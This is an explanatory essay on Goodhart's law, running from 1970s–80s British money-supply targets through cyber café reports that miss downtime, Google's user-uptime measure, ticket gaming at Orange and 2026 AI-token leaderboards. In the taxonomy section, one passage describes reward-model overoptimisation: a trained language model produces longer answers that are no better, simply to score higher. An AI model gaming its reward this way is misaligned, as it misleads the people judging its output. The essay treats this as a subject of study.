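# Goodhart's law and measurement failure, from a cyber café's usage reports to AI benchmarks

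## What Goodhart's law says and why proxies fail

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to become less reliable once people use it to guide decisions. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the remark in 1975 while working at the Bank of England, which was then trying to manage the economy by watching the money supply. Most people know a later, shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Writers now apply it to exam results, hospital waiting times, citation counts and the tests that companies use to compare AI models.

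What people want, the *goal*, is often slow, expensive or impossible to measure, so they measure a *proxy*, something that usually goes along with it. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, gives a classroom example. A teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more. The number of questions is a decent proxy for the goal, learning, as long as the teacher only watches. Then the teacher announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. The proxy is now a *target*, a number that people can change and are rewarded or penalized for. Pupils raise their hands even when they have nothing to ask, the pointless questions take up lesson time, and the count rises while learning stays flat or falls.

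The damage depends on the *optimisation pressure*, meaning how strongly the proxy is pushed up. A question count worth 1% of the grade would probably do little harm, but one worth half the grade could ruin the lesson. The pressure can come from people's efforts to raise their scores, from picking the top scorer out of a large crowd, or from training a machine-learning model to score well on the proxy.

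### The Bank of England and the money supply

Goodhart went to the Bank in 1968 on a two-year secondment and stayed until 1985. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), he recalls that the Bank assigned him to find out whether the *demand for money* was predictable, meaning whether the amount of cash and bank deposits that people and firms wanted to hold followed reliably from their incomes and from interest rates. If it did, the Bank could restrain money growth by raising interest rates instead of ordering banks to limit their lending, as it had done more or less continuously since 1939. The study, published in 1970, found a fairly stable relationship, both for a narrow total of cash and deposits payable on demand (M1) and for a broad total that added interest-bearing deposits (M3, later £M3).

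The Bank used this result as one argument for dropping the lending controls in 1971. Within a couple of years the relationship for broad money had broken down. Banks, now free to compete for deposits, bid up the rates they paid large depositors until some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a bank loan and redepositing the money. Each round trip added to M3 without financing any spending. In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, even though rates reached 13%. M1, which excluded most of the deposits banks were competing for, did not diverge in this way. In *Setting monetary objectives*, Fforde (1982), an adviser to the Bank's Governor, called econometric work on the 1960s figures useless after the reforms.

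Similar relationships broke down in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. Goodhart noticed that the worst breakdown almost always affected the definition of money that the country's central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He turned this observation into what he calls a jocular footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia.

None of this deterred governments. Broad money had surged before inflation did, which convinced most British monetarists (economists who held that inflation follows money growth) that broad money was the right measure to watch after all. The Conservative government elected in 1979 put £M3 at the centre of its plans, despite warnings from the Bank, and from Goodhart in particular, that its link with incomes was too unreliable for this. In his Budget speech of March 1980, the Chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, set a target range for £M3 growth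 of 7 to 11% a year until April 1981, falling to around 6% by 1983–84 (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1980).

Howe also announced the end of the "corset", a limit on the growth of banks' interest-bearing deposits. The corset had pushed some lending into channels that £M3 did not count, and officials expected part of it to return. Goodhart and his colleagues forecast that £M3 would rise by somewhat over 2% in June 1980, but it rose by nearly 5%. The Bank of England's *Economic commentary* (1980) estimated that £M3 was growing at an annual rate of 24% by mid-November. Howe told the Commons in December that the underlying rate was probably about 20% after allowing for the corset (Hansard, 1980). The MP he was answering then asked whether inflation at a similar rate would follow in 18 to 30 months and, if not, whether that cast doubt on the theory.

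No such inflation followed. Inflation fell below 10% in April 1982 and was around 3% in the autumn of 1986, although £M3 had by then more than doubled since May 1979. The *velocity* of money, the ratio of national income to the stock of money, had changed. According to the Governor's October 1986 lecture, *Financial change and broad money* (Bank of England), the velocity of broad money rose fairly steadily from the end of the war until 1979, apart from a short interruption in 1971–73, but had fallen by an average of 4% a year since 1980. The government had met its annual £M3 target in two years out of six, and in one of those two only after raising the range. By May 1987 the Governor was speaking of "the absence of a sterling M3 target" (The Spectator, 1987).

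If ministers had trusted £M3 in 1980, they would have raised interest rates in the middle of a steep recession. Instead, they cut rates from 17% to 12% between July 1980 and March 1981, because they judged from output, profits and a soaring exchange rate that policy was tight enough. They could tell that £M3 had become misleading only because they had other measures to compare it with.

The episode is only suggestive evidence for a law. The government abolished exchange controls in 1979 and the corset in 1980, and banks then moved into mortgage lending. These changes would have increased £M3 even if nobody had been targeting it. M1 may have stayed reliable in the early 1970s because of what it excluded, not because the Bank cared less about it. The pattern across countries is harder to explain away, but the memoir gives no count of cases.

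### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Three wordings go by roughly the same name but make different claims. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Goodhart's own version, in which a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when somebody tries to use it as a means of control. A regularity here is a relationship between two quantities. £M3 remained an accurate count of certain bank deposits throughout the 1980s, but the inference from deposits to spending failed, which could have happened even if every banker had been honest. Goodhart's claim is close to the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the new rules.

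Donald Campbell, an American psychologist and social scientist, was concerned with people manipulating a measure. Campbell's law holds that the more weight a quantitative social indicator has in social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law has no counterpart to the claim about distorting the process. Campbell's example, from 1976, was the school achievement test. Under ordinary teaching, scores may indicate well enough how a school is doing, but once they become the purpose of teaching, they stop indicating that and the teaching gets worse. Versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969, so it probably came before Goodhart's. Manheim relates the difference between the laws to their authors' professions. Campbell, the social scientist, saw participants exploiting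 metrics, while Goodhart, the economist, saw an inference break when the rules changed.

The popular version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She took the idea from a chapter by Keith Hoskin. Her version is the easiest to remember and also the broadest, since it drops both Goodhart's regularity and Campbell's corruption and condemns targets in general. The essay *goodhart's law, slight return* argues that it can't be right as stated, because the number of smallpox cases remains a good measure of smallpox even when a vaccination programme aims to reduce it. Goodhart himself advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, so he did not oppose targets as such. On the essay's reading, the law concerns only indirect measures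 and gives managers little more than a warning that they are relying on one.

A reader of the essay replied that nobody can count smallpox cases. Health officials count only the cases that somebody detected and reported, and they can lower that number by testing less. The reply seems correct, but it doesn't refute Goodhart's narrower wording. Reported cases are a proxy for actual cases, usually a close one, and the relationship between the two is the kind of regularity that pressure can break. The damage a target does then depends on how much what people count differs from what they want, and on whether anyone with a reason to change the number can exploit the difference.

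### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They sort these cases into four kinds, which often occur together.

The *regressional* kind comes from selection alone. A proxy always differs somewhat from the goal, so whoever ranks highest on it probably owes part of their score to that difference. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball club that drafts players on height alone and gets very tall players who are not the best available.

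In the *extremal* kind, pressure pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. This can happen because the true relationship was always a curve, but looked straight over the short stretch people had observed. It can also happen because something changes at a boundary, as when the wind exceeds a wind gauge's design limit and the readings come out too low. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional kind to interpolation and the extremal kind to extrapolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the pressure rises.

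The *causal* kind arises when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. A teacher who alters the marks in the register, for example, raises the scores without improving what pupils have learned. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a subtler version in machine learning. Developers often train a language model on scores from a second language model, the *reward model*, which has learned from human judgements how to rate answers. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may treat length as a sign of quality, and training for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

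The *adversarial* kind requires a second party with its own goals. In an often-repeated story, which Manheim and Garrabrant call supposed history, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. There the bounty created the motive. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from a case where the other party already had a different goal, learned which metric the regulator would use, and arranged things so that selecting on that metric served that goal.

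*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to the blog post in which Garrabrant first set out the four kinds, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful and that the regressional one does not feel like what the original law was about. The second objection has some force. The Bank's case was mostly a causal failure, with a little adversarial round-tripping, because the 1971 reforms changed how banks behaved. In a regressional failure, nothing in the world changes, but results still fall short of what the measure suggested, by an amount one can calculate.

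### The best of a thousand

A firm wants to hire one programmer from a pool of applicants and gives them all a test. Suppose that skill, the goal, varies among applicants with a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of zero. Luck on the day varies by just as much and has nothing to do with skill. Both follow the normal bell curve, and the test score, the proxy, is their sum. The expected skill of an applicant with a given score is then

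expected goal = proxy score × (variance of goal) ÷ (variance of goal + variance of noise)

With equal variances the fraction is 100 ÷ 200, so the expected skill is half the score. The scores have a standard deviation of about 14.1 points, the square root of 200. The best of 1,000 applicants will on average score about 3.2 standard deviations, or 45.8 points, above the mean. Of that advantage, 22.9 points are skill and 22.9 are luck, even though nobody cheated and the test isn't biased for or against anyone.

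| Applicants | Top test score | Expected skill of the top scorer | Skill of the most skilled applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 35.5 | 17.7 | 25.1 |
| 1,000 | 45.8 | 22.9 | 32.4 |

All figures are averages over many such pools. Choosing from more applicants increases the overstatement, from about 11 points with ten applicants to about 23 with a thousand, but it also produces a better hire. Hiring the top scorer gets the firm roughly 70% of the gain in skill over an average applicant that it could have had with perfect knowledge, while hiring at random gets it none. The firm should therefore still hire the top scorer, but it should not expect that person's skill to match the 45.8-point score.

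Across all applicants, the correlation between score and skill is 0.71. Within the top tenth by score, it drops to about 0.38, because those applicants differ little in score, while skill at any given score varies as much among them as in the rest of the pool. A manager who meets only people from the top tenth could easily conclude, wrongly, that the test had stopped working.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four effects because it affects every inexact measure. It is also the easiest to correct. *Embedded Agency* recommends using Bayes, which here means halving every score. This leaves the ranking unchanged, but the ranking can change if some scores are noisier than others. For example, 40 points on this test imply an expected skill of 20, while 30 points on a longer test with a quarter of the noise variance imply 24. All of this depends on well-behaved noise.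 In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that whether over-optimising is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal.

### Blind spots, lost correlation and gaming

A *blind spot* is a part of the goal that the measure cannot capture even when nobody is trying to influence it. It differs from the failures in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, which all require some pressure, even if it is only the mild pressure of picking a winner. The teacher's tally of questions missed the pupil who says nothing and reads at home, both before and after the grading rule. Manheim mentions nutrition research, where scientists have often relied on what people say they eat because it is easy to collect. Such reports are inaccurate even when nobody has anything to gain by lying.

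People often call any misleading number a case of Goodhart's law, which obscures why the number misleads. If it would have missed what matters even when nobody had a reason to move it, the fault is a blind spot, and neither lowering the stakes nor punishing cheats will fix it. If the number used to track the goal and then stopped, there are two possible causes. Selection or changed conditions may have broken the correlation while everyone behaved honestly. Or somebody, or some trained system, may have raised the proxy through actions that did not serve the goal. This is *gaming*, and it does not require an intention to deceive.

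£M3 suffered from all of these problems. It had a blind spot because it left out deposits at building societies, the mutual lenders that financed most British house purchases, although households had come to treat these deposits much like bank deposits. Banks and their customers gamed it while the corset was in force by moving lending into forms it didn't count, and Fforde writes of "cosmetic" manipulation of the aggregate. After 1980, open competition for deposits broke the link between money and spending without anyone manipulating the measure. Gaming is easiest in a blind spot, because people under pressure can neglect whatever the measure omits, or hide things there, without hurting the score.

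AI testing has its own terms for much the same problems. The usual proxy is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, often on a public ranking called a *leaderboard*. A *grader* is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as correct. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can raise a score unintentionally, because developers collect training text in bulk from the internet, where benchmark questions circulate. The standard precaution is a *held-out test*, whose questions developers never see and so cannot fit their system to. *Construct validity*, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures the intended ability. A held-out test can lack it entirely, for example if it is meant to test reasoning but its questions require only recall.

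## A cyber café whose usage reports could not see downtime

A measure that leaves out something important can mislead a manager even when nobody has a reason to manipulate it. The owner of a cyber café, a shop that rents out internet-connected computers by the minute, aims to provide a service that works whenever a customer wants it. The billing program counts sessions, hours and money, which are easier to measure. It records customers who sit down and pay, but not those who leave because the connection is down.

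### What the café's program records

HandyCafe is a program for running cyber cafés. Its manual page *Sessions and Computer Statistics* lists the figures an owner gets for each PC: sessions, total duration, revenue, average session and date of last use. Other panels show the busiest hours and the number of stations that earned nothing. None of these figures measures how long a machine or the internet link was out of order. According to HandyCafe's *How to Generate Reports*, the owner can also export the session history to a spreadsheet, but it has one line per session, so a machine that nobody could use has no line.

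The manual does warn that rarely used PCs may have hardware problems, stand in a poor spot or be surplus to needs. The right response could be to repair the PC, move it or sell it, so the owner still has to go and look. The warning also depends on comparing machines, and none stands out when the link fails because it fails for all of them.

An outage can even make the next one look normal. HandyCafe's *Reports* describes the program's forecast as the average for the same weekday over the last eight weeks. If the link failed on four of the last eight Fridays, the forecast for this Friday will be low, and another Friday with an outage will roughly match it.

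The raw log does contain traces of downtime. Each exported line has a start and an end time, so an owner who sorted them might notice that every session on a busy afternoon ended within a few minutes of the others and that no new one began for three hours. Monthly totals hide such gaps, and a gap at nine in the morning may only mean that nobody came. Some programs record more. Antamedia, a rival vendor, offers a report that lists each computer's runtime, reboots, errors and shutdowns alongside usage and sales, which would expose a failed computer. But a working PC that lost its internet connection would keep running, and the owner could suspect the problem only from the report's download and upload columns.

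### Two months in numbers

The café in the following table is hypothetical. It has 20 machines and opens 12 hours a day, 30 days a month. In Month A everything works. In Month B five machines are broken all month and the link is down for three hours a day.

| | Month A | Month B |
|---|---|---|
| Working machines | 20 | 15 |
| Hours a day with a working link | 12 | 9 |
| Machine-hours available | 7,200 | 4,050 |
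| Machine-hours used | 3,600 | 2,835 |
| Daily hours of use per working machine | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Daily hours of use per installed machine | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Used share of available machine-hours | 50% | 70% |

The café has 4,050 available hours in Month B, 56% of the 7,200 it had in Month A. Yet use per working machine rises from 6.0 to 6.3 hours a day, because customers crowd onto the remaining machines and into the remaining hours. The share of available hours that customers use rises from 50% to 70%. An owner who judged the café by either ratio would conclude that business was improving.

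Camara, a charity that supplies computers to schools, uses ratios like these in a dashboard that tracks how much pupils use the computers. Camara's *Computer Usage* defines its main indicator as the month's total hours of use, divided by the number of working computers and then by 22, the assumed number of school days. A second version divides by the number of computers that sent in data that month. Both versions leave a broken computer out of the denominator as well as the numerator. This is reasonable for checking whether pupils use the computers they have, but it makes the ratios a poor measure of how well a school is served. The dashboard also gives the number of computers that connected at least once in the month, so a careful reader could notice a school going from 20 to 15, but a computer that connected on the first day and broke on the second still counts.

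Dividing by all installed machines stops the ratio from rising, and in the café it falls from 6.0 to 4.7 hours. But it would fall by the same amount in a month when all 20 machines and the link worked perfectly and customers wanted 21% less time. Total hours, the most obvious figure in the report, also fall by 21% in both cases. The panel of stations without revenue would show the five broken machines, but a reader could not tell from the totals whether usage fell because of three hours of daily downtime or because customers were less interested.

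An owner has good reason to suspect that customers have lost interest. Mwanaspoti's *Kenyan cyber cafés reinvent as smartphones kill browsing business* describes a Nairobi café in August 2026 with more than 15 empty monitors and one customer browsing. Its owner, Lillian, says business has fallen by about 90% and blames smartphones. She has cut her staff from four to one, tried a cheap all-day offer and plans to close within a year. These responses make sense when demand is vanishing, but they would not fix a faulty line. At her price of one shilling a minute, the imaginary café's takings would drop from 216,000 to 170,100 shillings between the two months. If demand had held steady, downtime would account for the entire loss of 45,900 shillings, but the owner might blame weak demand and sell computers.

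An owner who stands behind the counter doesn't need a usage report to know that the internet is down. Chris Ngotho, who runs a PlayStation business in the Kenyan city of Nakuru, told Nation.Africa that he had to close during a week-long outage in 2025 (*New Kenya Power guidelines cause internet outage in several parts of Nakuru*). The reports mislead people who rely on them from a distance, such as the owner of several branches, a charity with computers in hundreds of schools, or anyone comparing this March with last March.

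Agencies that set up computer kiosks in Indian villages were in that position. *Review of Research on Rural PC Kiosks* (Kuriyan and Toyama, 2007), which draws on surveys of 300 kiosks and visits to 200, mostly in India, lists unreliable electricity and phone lines among the well-known problems. It also observes that less successful operators often complain about poor connectivity, while successful ones manage in spite of it. That may be true, but without outage records an agency can't tell whether a struggling operator runs the kiosk badly or has a worse line. Veeraraghavan, Singh and colleagues (2005), in *Towards Accurate Measurement of Computer Usage in a Rural Kiosk*, developed logging software for kiosks because even regular computer users are poor at estimating their own use. Even with more accurate counts, the agency would still need to know how much use the kiosk could have supported.

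### Use and quality in Macha

In Macha, a village in southern Zambia, researchers could compare use with quality because they recorded the traffic through the local internet gateway. About 300 people there, including the customers of an internet café, shared one satellite link with a guaranteed download speed of 128 kilobits per second. *Internet usage and performance analysis of a rural wireless network in Macha* (Johnson, Belding and colleagues, 2010) analysed two weeks of traffic from February 2010. *Traffic Characterization and Internet Usage in Rural Africa* (Johnson, Pejovic and colleagues) analysed the same recording and added 37 interviews in Macha and in Dwesa, a village in South Africa.

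Power cuts appear in this recording only as dips in the number of active addresses. Some dips don't reach zero, because laptops and a few wireless routers ran on batteries. The 2010 paper attributes four dips on one Wednesday and Thursday to power failures, but the later paper counts three power failures on the same two days. Residents said in interviews that the power fails about six times a month, for anything from an hour to a few days, which two weeks of traffic could not have shown.

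The satellite link failed one Saturday evening, and the number of web requests per hour climbed to its peak while 90% of them returned the error "service unavailable". Johnson and colleagues suspect that an automated program kept retrying. A report that counted requests would have shown the outage as the network's busiest time.

Even when the link was up, it was often barely usable. A satellite round trip takes about 0.56 seconds, but daytime round trips in Macha often averaged between 3 and 10 seconds because the link was congested. About 86% of web requests succeeded over ten days, but this figure does not distinguish pages that arrived at once from those that arrived after the user had lost patience.

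People adapted to these conditions, so their usage is an unreliable guide to what they wanted. Villagers made 3,162 requests for YouTube videos in the two weeks, and at times six users requested the same video within ten minutes. That was enough to saturate the link, so downloads failed or users gave up on them. Of the return visits to YouTube, 79% came within an hour of the previous visit. Johnson and colleagues think that people who found the link fast enough for video watched several while they could. They also note that YouTube's suggestions of related videos would produce the same pattern. If the first explanation is right, a week with little video traffic may reflect bad connections rather than low interest.

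In April 2011 Macha replaced its satellite link with a terrestrial radio link of up to 2 megabits per second, at three times the monthly price. In *The Increased Bandwidth Fallacy*, Zheleva, Schmitt and colleagues compared the month before the change with the month after it and another about three months later.

| | Before | Just after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average load (kilobits per second) | 367 | 495 | 648 |
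| Average round trip (seconds) | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Requests that timed out (web error 408) | 17,146 | 68 | 162 |

Load rose at both steps, but for different reasons. In the first month people behaved much as before, and the extra traffic came largely from software updates that could finally finish. By the third month people had taken up video and were uploading more. The average round trip now took more than twice as long as on the old link. The data in failed uploads had grown by 222% and in failed downloads by 91%, and about half of the bytes people tried to upload did not get through. Usage therefore rose steadily, both in the month when the service improved and later when parts of it got worse.

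The deterioration was real but not uniform. The median round trip stayed below its level on the old link, and the average rose partly because people were now reaching servers further away. Timeouts remained rare. The count of failures is a proxy. Zheleva and colleagues treat any connection without a normal closing signal as failed, which probably includes some that users cut short. Power and network outages also stopped the recording, so the traffic record has gaps. An average over only the recorded hours would omit the outages, just as Camara's ratio omits broken computers.

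### Why neither time nor requests will do

Google faced a similar problem with Gmail, Drive and its other office applications, then sold together as G Suite. Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *Meaningful Availability*, begin with a general form that covers every measure of whether a service works:

availability = good service ÷ total demanded service

The traditional version divides *uptime*, the time during which the service works, by uptime plus downtime. This suits a machine that is either on or off. A service that runs on thousands of machines hardly ever fails for everyone at once, and with hundreds of millions of users it is always failing for someone, sometimes for reasons outside the service. Hauer and colleagues once traced a single user's Gmail outage to outside services the user had authorized, which were flooding the account with huge requests.

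Somebody therefore has to decide how much failure counts as "down". Google's contract with G Suite customers set the threshold at an error rate above 5%. An error rate of 5.1% then counts the same as one of 99%, while a rate of exactly 5% doesn't count as downtime at all. An hour of downtime at night also counts as much as an hour at the busiest time of day.

Counting requests avoids the threshold. The *success ratio*, which Gmail used before, is the fraction of requests that succeed. But the most active users of G Suite send about a thousand times as many requests as the least active ones, so they affect the ratio about a thousand times as much. The ratio also understates an outage when people give up and stop sending requests, and overstates it when programs retry every few seconds, as happened on that Saturday in Macha.

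Google also tried *probes*, artificial requests sent at regular intervals. These work well for simple systems, such as a network that only passes packets along. But an application like Gmail has hundreds of kinds of operation, and searching a mailbox with a few messages differs from searching one with millions. Despite years of effort, Google's engineers could not make probes resemble real work. When the system that served Gmail attachments failed, for example, only a probe that opened an attachment would have detected the failure.

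### User-uptime

The solution in *Meaningful Availability* is to treat each user's own requests as the probes and to measure time between them:

user-uptime = total uptime of all users ÷ (total uptime + total downtime of all users)

For each user, the program takes the requests in order and labels the gap between each one and the next. A gap counts as uptime if the earlier request succeeded and as downtime if it failed, on the reasoning that people assume a service is still broken until they see otherwise. If the gap is longer than a fixed cutoff, the program treats the user as away and counts it as neither. Hauer and colleagues set the cutoff so that 99% of the gaps between a user's requests are shorter, which for Gmail gave 30 minutes.

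The cutoff exists because of holidays. People tend to retry a failed request until it works, so the last request before a two-week break probably succeeded. Without a cutoff, the whole break would count as uptime.

Suppose a user's requests succeed at 9:00 and 9:05, but one fails at 9:10. The service recovers by 9:20. In the first two cases below, the user's requests at 9:20 and 9:30 succeed, and the measurement ends at 9:30.

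| What happens after the failure at 9:10 | Failed requests | Success ratio | User-uptime |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user waits and tries again at 9:20 | 1 | 80% | 67% |
| A program retries every ten seconds until 9:20 | 60 | 6% | 67% |
| The user leaves and comes back successfully at 11:00 | 1 | 75% | 100% |

In the first two cases the user had 20 good minutes and 10 bad ones, so user-uptime is the same for both, but the success ratio is 80% in one and 6% in the other. Hauer and colleagues found the same advantage when they simulated 10,000 users with a 15-minute outage in each hour. User-uptime stayed close to the true figure of 75%, while automatic retries pushed the success ratio below it.

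In the third case, the gap from 9:10 to 11:00 exceeds the cutoff, so it counts as absence and the outage disappears from the result. With a two-hour cutoff, the same morning would score 8%. Hauer and colleagues write that user-uptime matches what users perceive even if they give up and try again a few hours later, but under their definition that holds only for the failures before the users gave up. The effect may be small for Gmail, where trying multiples of the 30-minute cutoff barely changed the results. Mail programs also keep checking for messages while their owner is away. The problem would be bigger for a service that people use only by hand, since the people most put off by an outage are the most likely to be missing from the data.

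### The worst minute, the worst hour, the worst day

Ten seconds of failure in every hour and one six-hour failure in a 90-day quarter add up to the same availability, 99.72%. Users can live with the first by clicking again. The second costs them most of a working day. To separate them, Google computes user-uptime for every possible window of a given length, such as every stretch of 60 minutes in the quarter, and keeps the lowest value. It then repeats this for other lengths, from one minute up to the whole period. The name for the result is *windowed user-uptime*. Assuming that the failures are total and that use is even round the clock, the two services compare as follows:

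| Length of window | Ten seconds every hour | Six hours once a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 83.3% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 99.7% | 0% |
| 1 day | 99.7% | 75% |
| 90 days | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Longer windows generally score better. A day divides into 24 whole hours, and at least one of them must score no better than the full day, so the worst hour can't be better than the worst day. When the scores are plotted against window length, the curve often has a bend, or *knee*, at roughly the length of the worst incident. In one quarter that Hauer and colleagues plot, overall availability was 99.991%, but availability in the worst minute was 92%, and the knee was at about two hours. Engineers can then look up when the worst two-hour window began and investigate it.

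### What Google found

Google had been using the measure across G Suite for about a year when the paper appeared. In one large group of users, the success ratio and user-uptime consistently differed. The most active 1% produced 62% of all events, so the success ratio mostly measured how well the service worked for them. In another case, Gmail seemed to be failing badly for a corporate customer with more than 100,000 users. A few of them had connected a third-party program that could not handle large mailboxes and kept retrying without a pause. Those users could still read their mail, and user-uptime barely changed.

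The old measure remained useful next to the new one. Over 30 days, both showed Drive getting worse from day 4 and recovering on day 26, which looked like a single fault. But the two curves separated on day 18 when plotted together, and this led the engineers to a second fault, which an attempted repair had introduced and which caused programs to retry differently. Windowing helped to tell Drive from Hangouts, Google's chat service, in a month when both had the same overall availability. Hangouts had one episode of about four hours, while Drive had many short ones that would return every month until somebody fixed their cause.

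All of these examples come from the company that invented the measure, which also rescaled its published curves to keep the true figures secret. In each case, an investigation explained why two numbers disagreed, but nobody compared either number with what users said about an outage. *User Uptime in Practice* (Mukherji, 2021) provides some outside support, reporting that Pinterest adopted user-uptime because its success rate made changes in users' experience hard to measure. In a small example from Mukherji's slides, two out of three requests succeed, a success rate of 66.7%, while the service is up for the user only a quarter of the time.

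The measure also takes a lot of work. It needs a log entry for every operation, with the user, the time and the outcome. Google took about a year to introduce it, and spent most of that deciding which operations to include and which failures a user might notice. Those decisions required judgment, and a wrong one would create a new gap in what the measure detects.

### Measuring from the café's side

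Google's logs would not help the café owner. They record a request only once it reaches Google's servers, and the published analysis leaves out faults in users' devices and mobile networks. When the café's link is down, its customers' requests never arrive, so Google cannot tell customers who are unable to connect from customers who are not trying to.

The café has to measure at its own end, where the task is simpler because a link only has to pass packets, and a probe can test that. Each machine could try to reach an outside server once a minute during opening hours and save the result, and any machine that saved nothing would count as down. In Month B this would give the owner the missing figure, 4,050 machine-hours out of 7,200. The owner could then use the session log to weight each hour by its usual custom. The link worked for 75% of opening hours, but if the three lost hours normally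 carried 40% of the day's custom, it worked for only 60% of demand.

Saving results where they are collected matters, as experience with two rural wireless networks in India showed. *Beyond Pilots*, by Surana, Patra and colleagues, describes one that connected village clinics to an eye hospital in Theni so that doctors could examine patients by video. At first, the administrators learned of an outage only if clinic staff phoned, which they did not always do. The team then programmed the routers to send regular status reports to a server in the United States. Over 143 days, only 1,510 of about 2,300 expected reports arrived from Theni, because the connection that carried them was itself unreliable. A missing report could mean that either the router or the connection had failed.

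Staff can also know that a link is down without knowing why. One of the hospital's links was down for two months while local staff kept checking the equipment at the far end. When Surana and colleagues flew in, they found that builders had put up a lift shaft directly in front of the hospital's own antenna.

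## Outage minutes and AI tokens as workplace targets

Nobody in the café or in Macha stood to gain from making the usage figures look better. Employees often do stand to gain, because their managers judge them by numbers the employees can change.

### Tickets and night work at Orange Portails

In his June 2026 essay *Building a Soviet Nail Factory*, Vincent Bernat recalls how a network team learned to meet its targets. He worked from 2008 to 2012 at Orange Portails, the division that ran the websites and search engine of the French telecom operator Orange. The title alludes to an old joke about a factory that met its quota for the number of nails by making tiny, useless ones.

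When the network team needed servers for a new service, it opened a ticket (a request in a tracking system), and the on-site team had them installed and cabled a week later. To measure the on-site team's performance, management counted the tickets completed in a year and asked for twice as many. Bernat and his colleagues then opened six tickets for each new service, one per server, instead of one, and the count more than doubled. Management asked for the same again the next year, so they opened a ticket for each server and each step. These tickets went to different people, who no longer handled them in order, and the teams needed meetings and "meta-tickets" to keep track. The extra tickets raised the count further. As the method spread to other teams, the time to deliver a new service grew from a couple of weeks to six months.

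Splitting a request into six tickets did harm because the staff organised their work by ticket, so the work broke into pieces too, which is the kind of distortion Campbell warned about.

The team also had to declare how long it expected each planned night operation to interrupt service, and management checked how accurate these predictions were. At first the engineers declared no interruption for most operations. They were right about four times in five, and the rest of the time service dropped out for about five seconds. When management told them to do better, they began declaring five seconds. Then one operation caused a 30-second interruption, which counted as a failure, and they ended up declaring ten minutes for most operations. Because ten minutes was far more than they needed, they stopped carefully shifting traffic out of the way and allowed themselves interruptions of five minutes.

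Bernat gives no totals, but his figures permit a rough comparison of 100 operations under each habit, assuming that in the later period every operation used the full five minutes:

| | Declaring no impact | Declaring ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Operations within the declared impact | 80 | 100 |
| Total interruption | 100 seconds | 500 minutes |

The indicator compared each interruption with a forecast made by the same people who did the work. A measure of the interruptions themselves, such as Google's user-uptime, would have got worse. Some padding was reasonable, since a forecast of "no impact" would have failed one time in five even though it was the most likely outcome of any one operation. The padding became harmful when the engineers began to treat it as permitted downtime.

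This account relies on the memory of one participant, Bernat, who warns that the events happened almost 15 years ago and that his memory is "a bit fuzzy". He also says he likes to tell the story as a warning about Goodhart's law, and retelling it for that purpose may have made it neater. He offers no ticket logs or outage records. The department had also operated like a start-up in his first years, so some of the slowdown could have come from becoming part of a big company. The story of the forecasts is easier to believe than the exact figures, because it requires only that engineers disliked being told they had failed. Bernat does not reject indicators, but he recommends letting the people who do the work help choose them and tying them to the quality of the service.

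### Ranking employees by tokens

In 2026 several technology companies began to watch how many AI tokens their employees used, a number that is even easier to raise. A *token* is a small piece of text that an AI model reads or writes, about three quarters of a word according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). AI companies commonly charge by the token, so an employer can see each person's use in its billing data. *Tokenmaxxing* is slang for using as many tokens as possible.

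Meta's ranking drew the most attention. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes the ranking, "Claudeonomics", which an employee built independently. It listed the 250 heaviest users among more than 85,000 staff and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Usage came to more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user accounted for 281 billion, which would cost about $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. Some employees left AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) running for hours to raise their totals. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a software industry newsletter, that Meta engineers said the top users were producing throwaway work and that careless AI-generated code seemed to have caused some outages.

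Others were more worried about coming last. A Microsoft engineer who feared looking like someone who "uses too little AI" told Gergely that they asked a model questions the documentation already answered, even though this was ten times slower, and had it prototype features nobody intended to build. At Salesforce, a small program on developers' screens showed a minimum expected spend, at one point $100 on one coding tool and $70 on another. Developers could also look up what their colleagues spent, and many aimed for slightly above the average. If everyone does that, the average keeps rising even if no manager raises the target.

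Amazon's ranking, KiroRank, scored activity on the company's AI platform for developers. Citing the Financial Times, Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that employees ran the AI on trivial tasks to raise their rank. Amazon had told them that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several believed that managers were watching anyway. One employee told 404 Media about cheating after management complained that they weren't using AI enough. So the ranking worked as a target despite Amazon's assurance and without any official reward.

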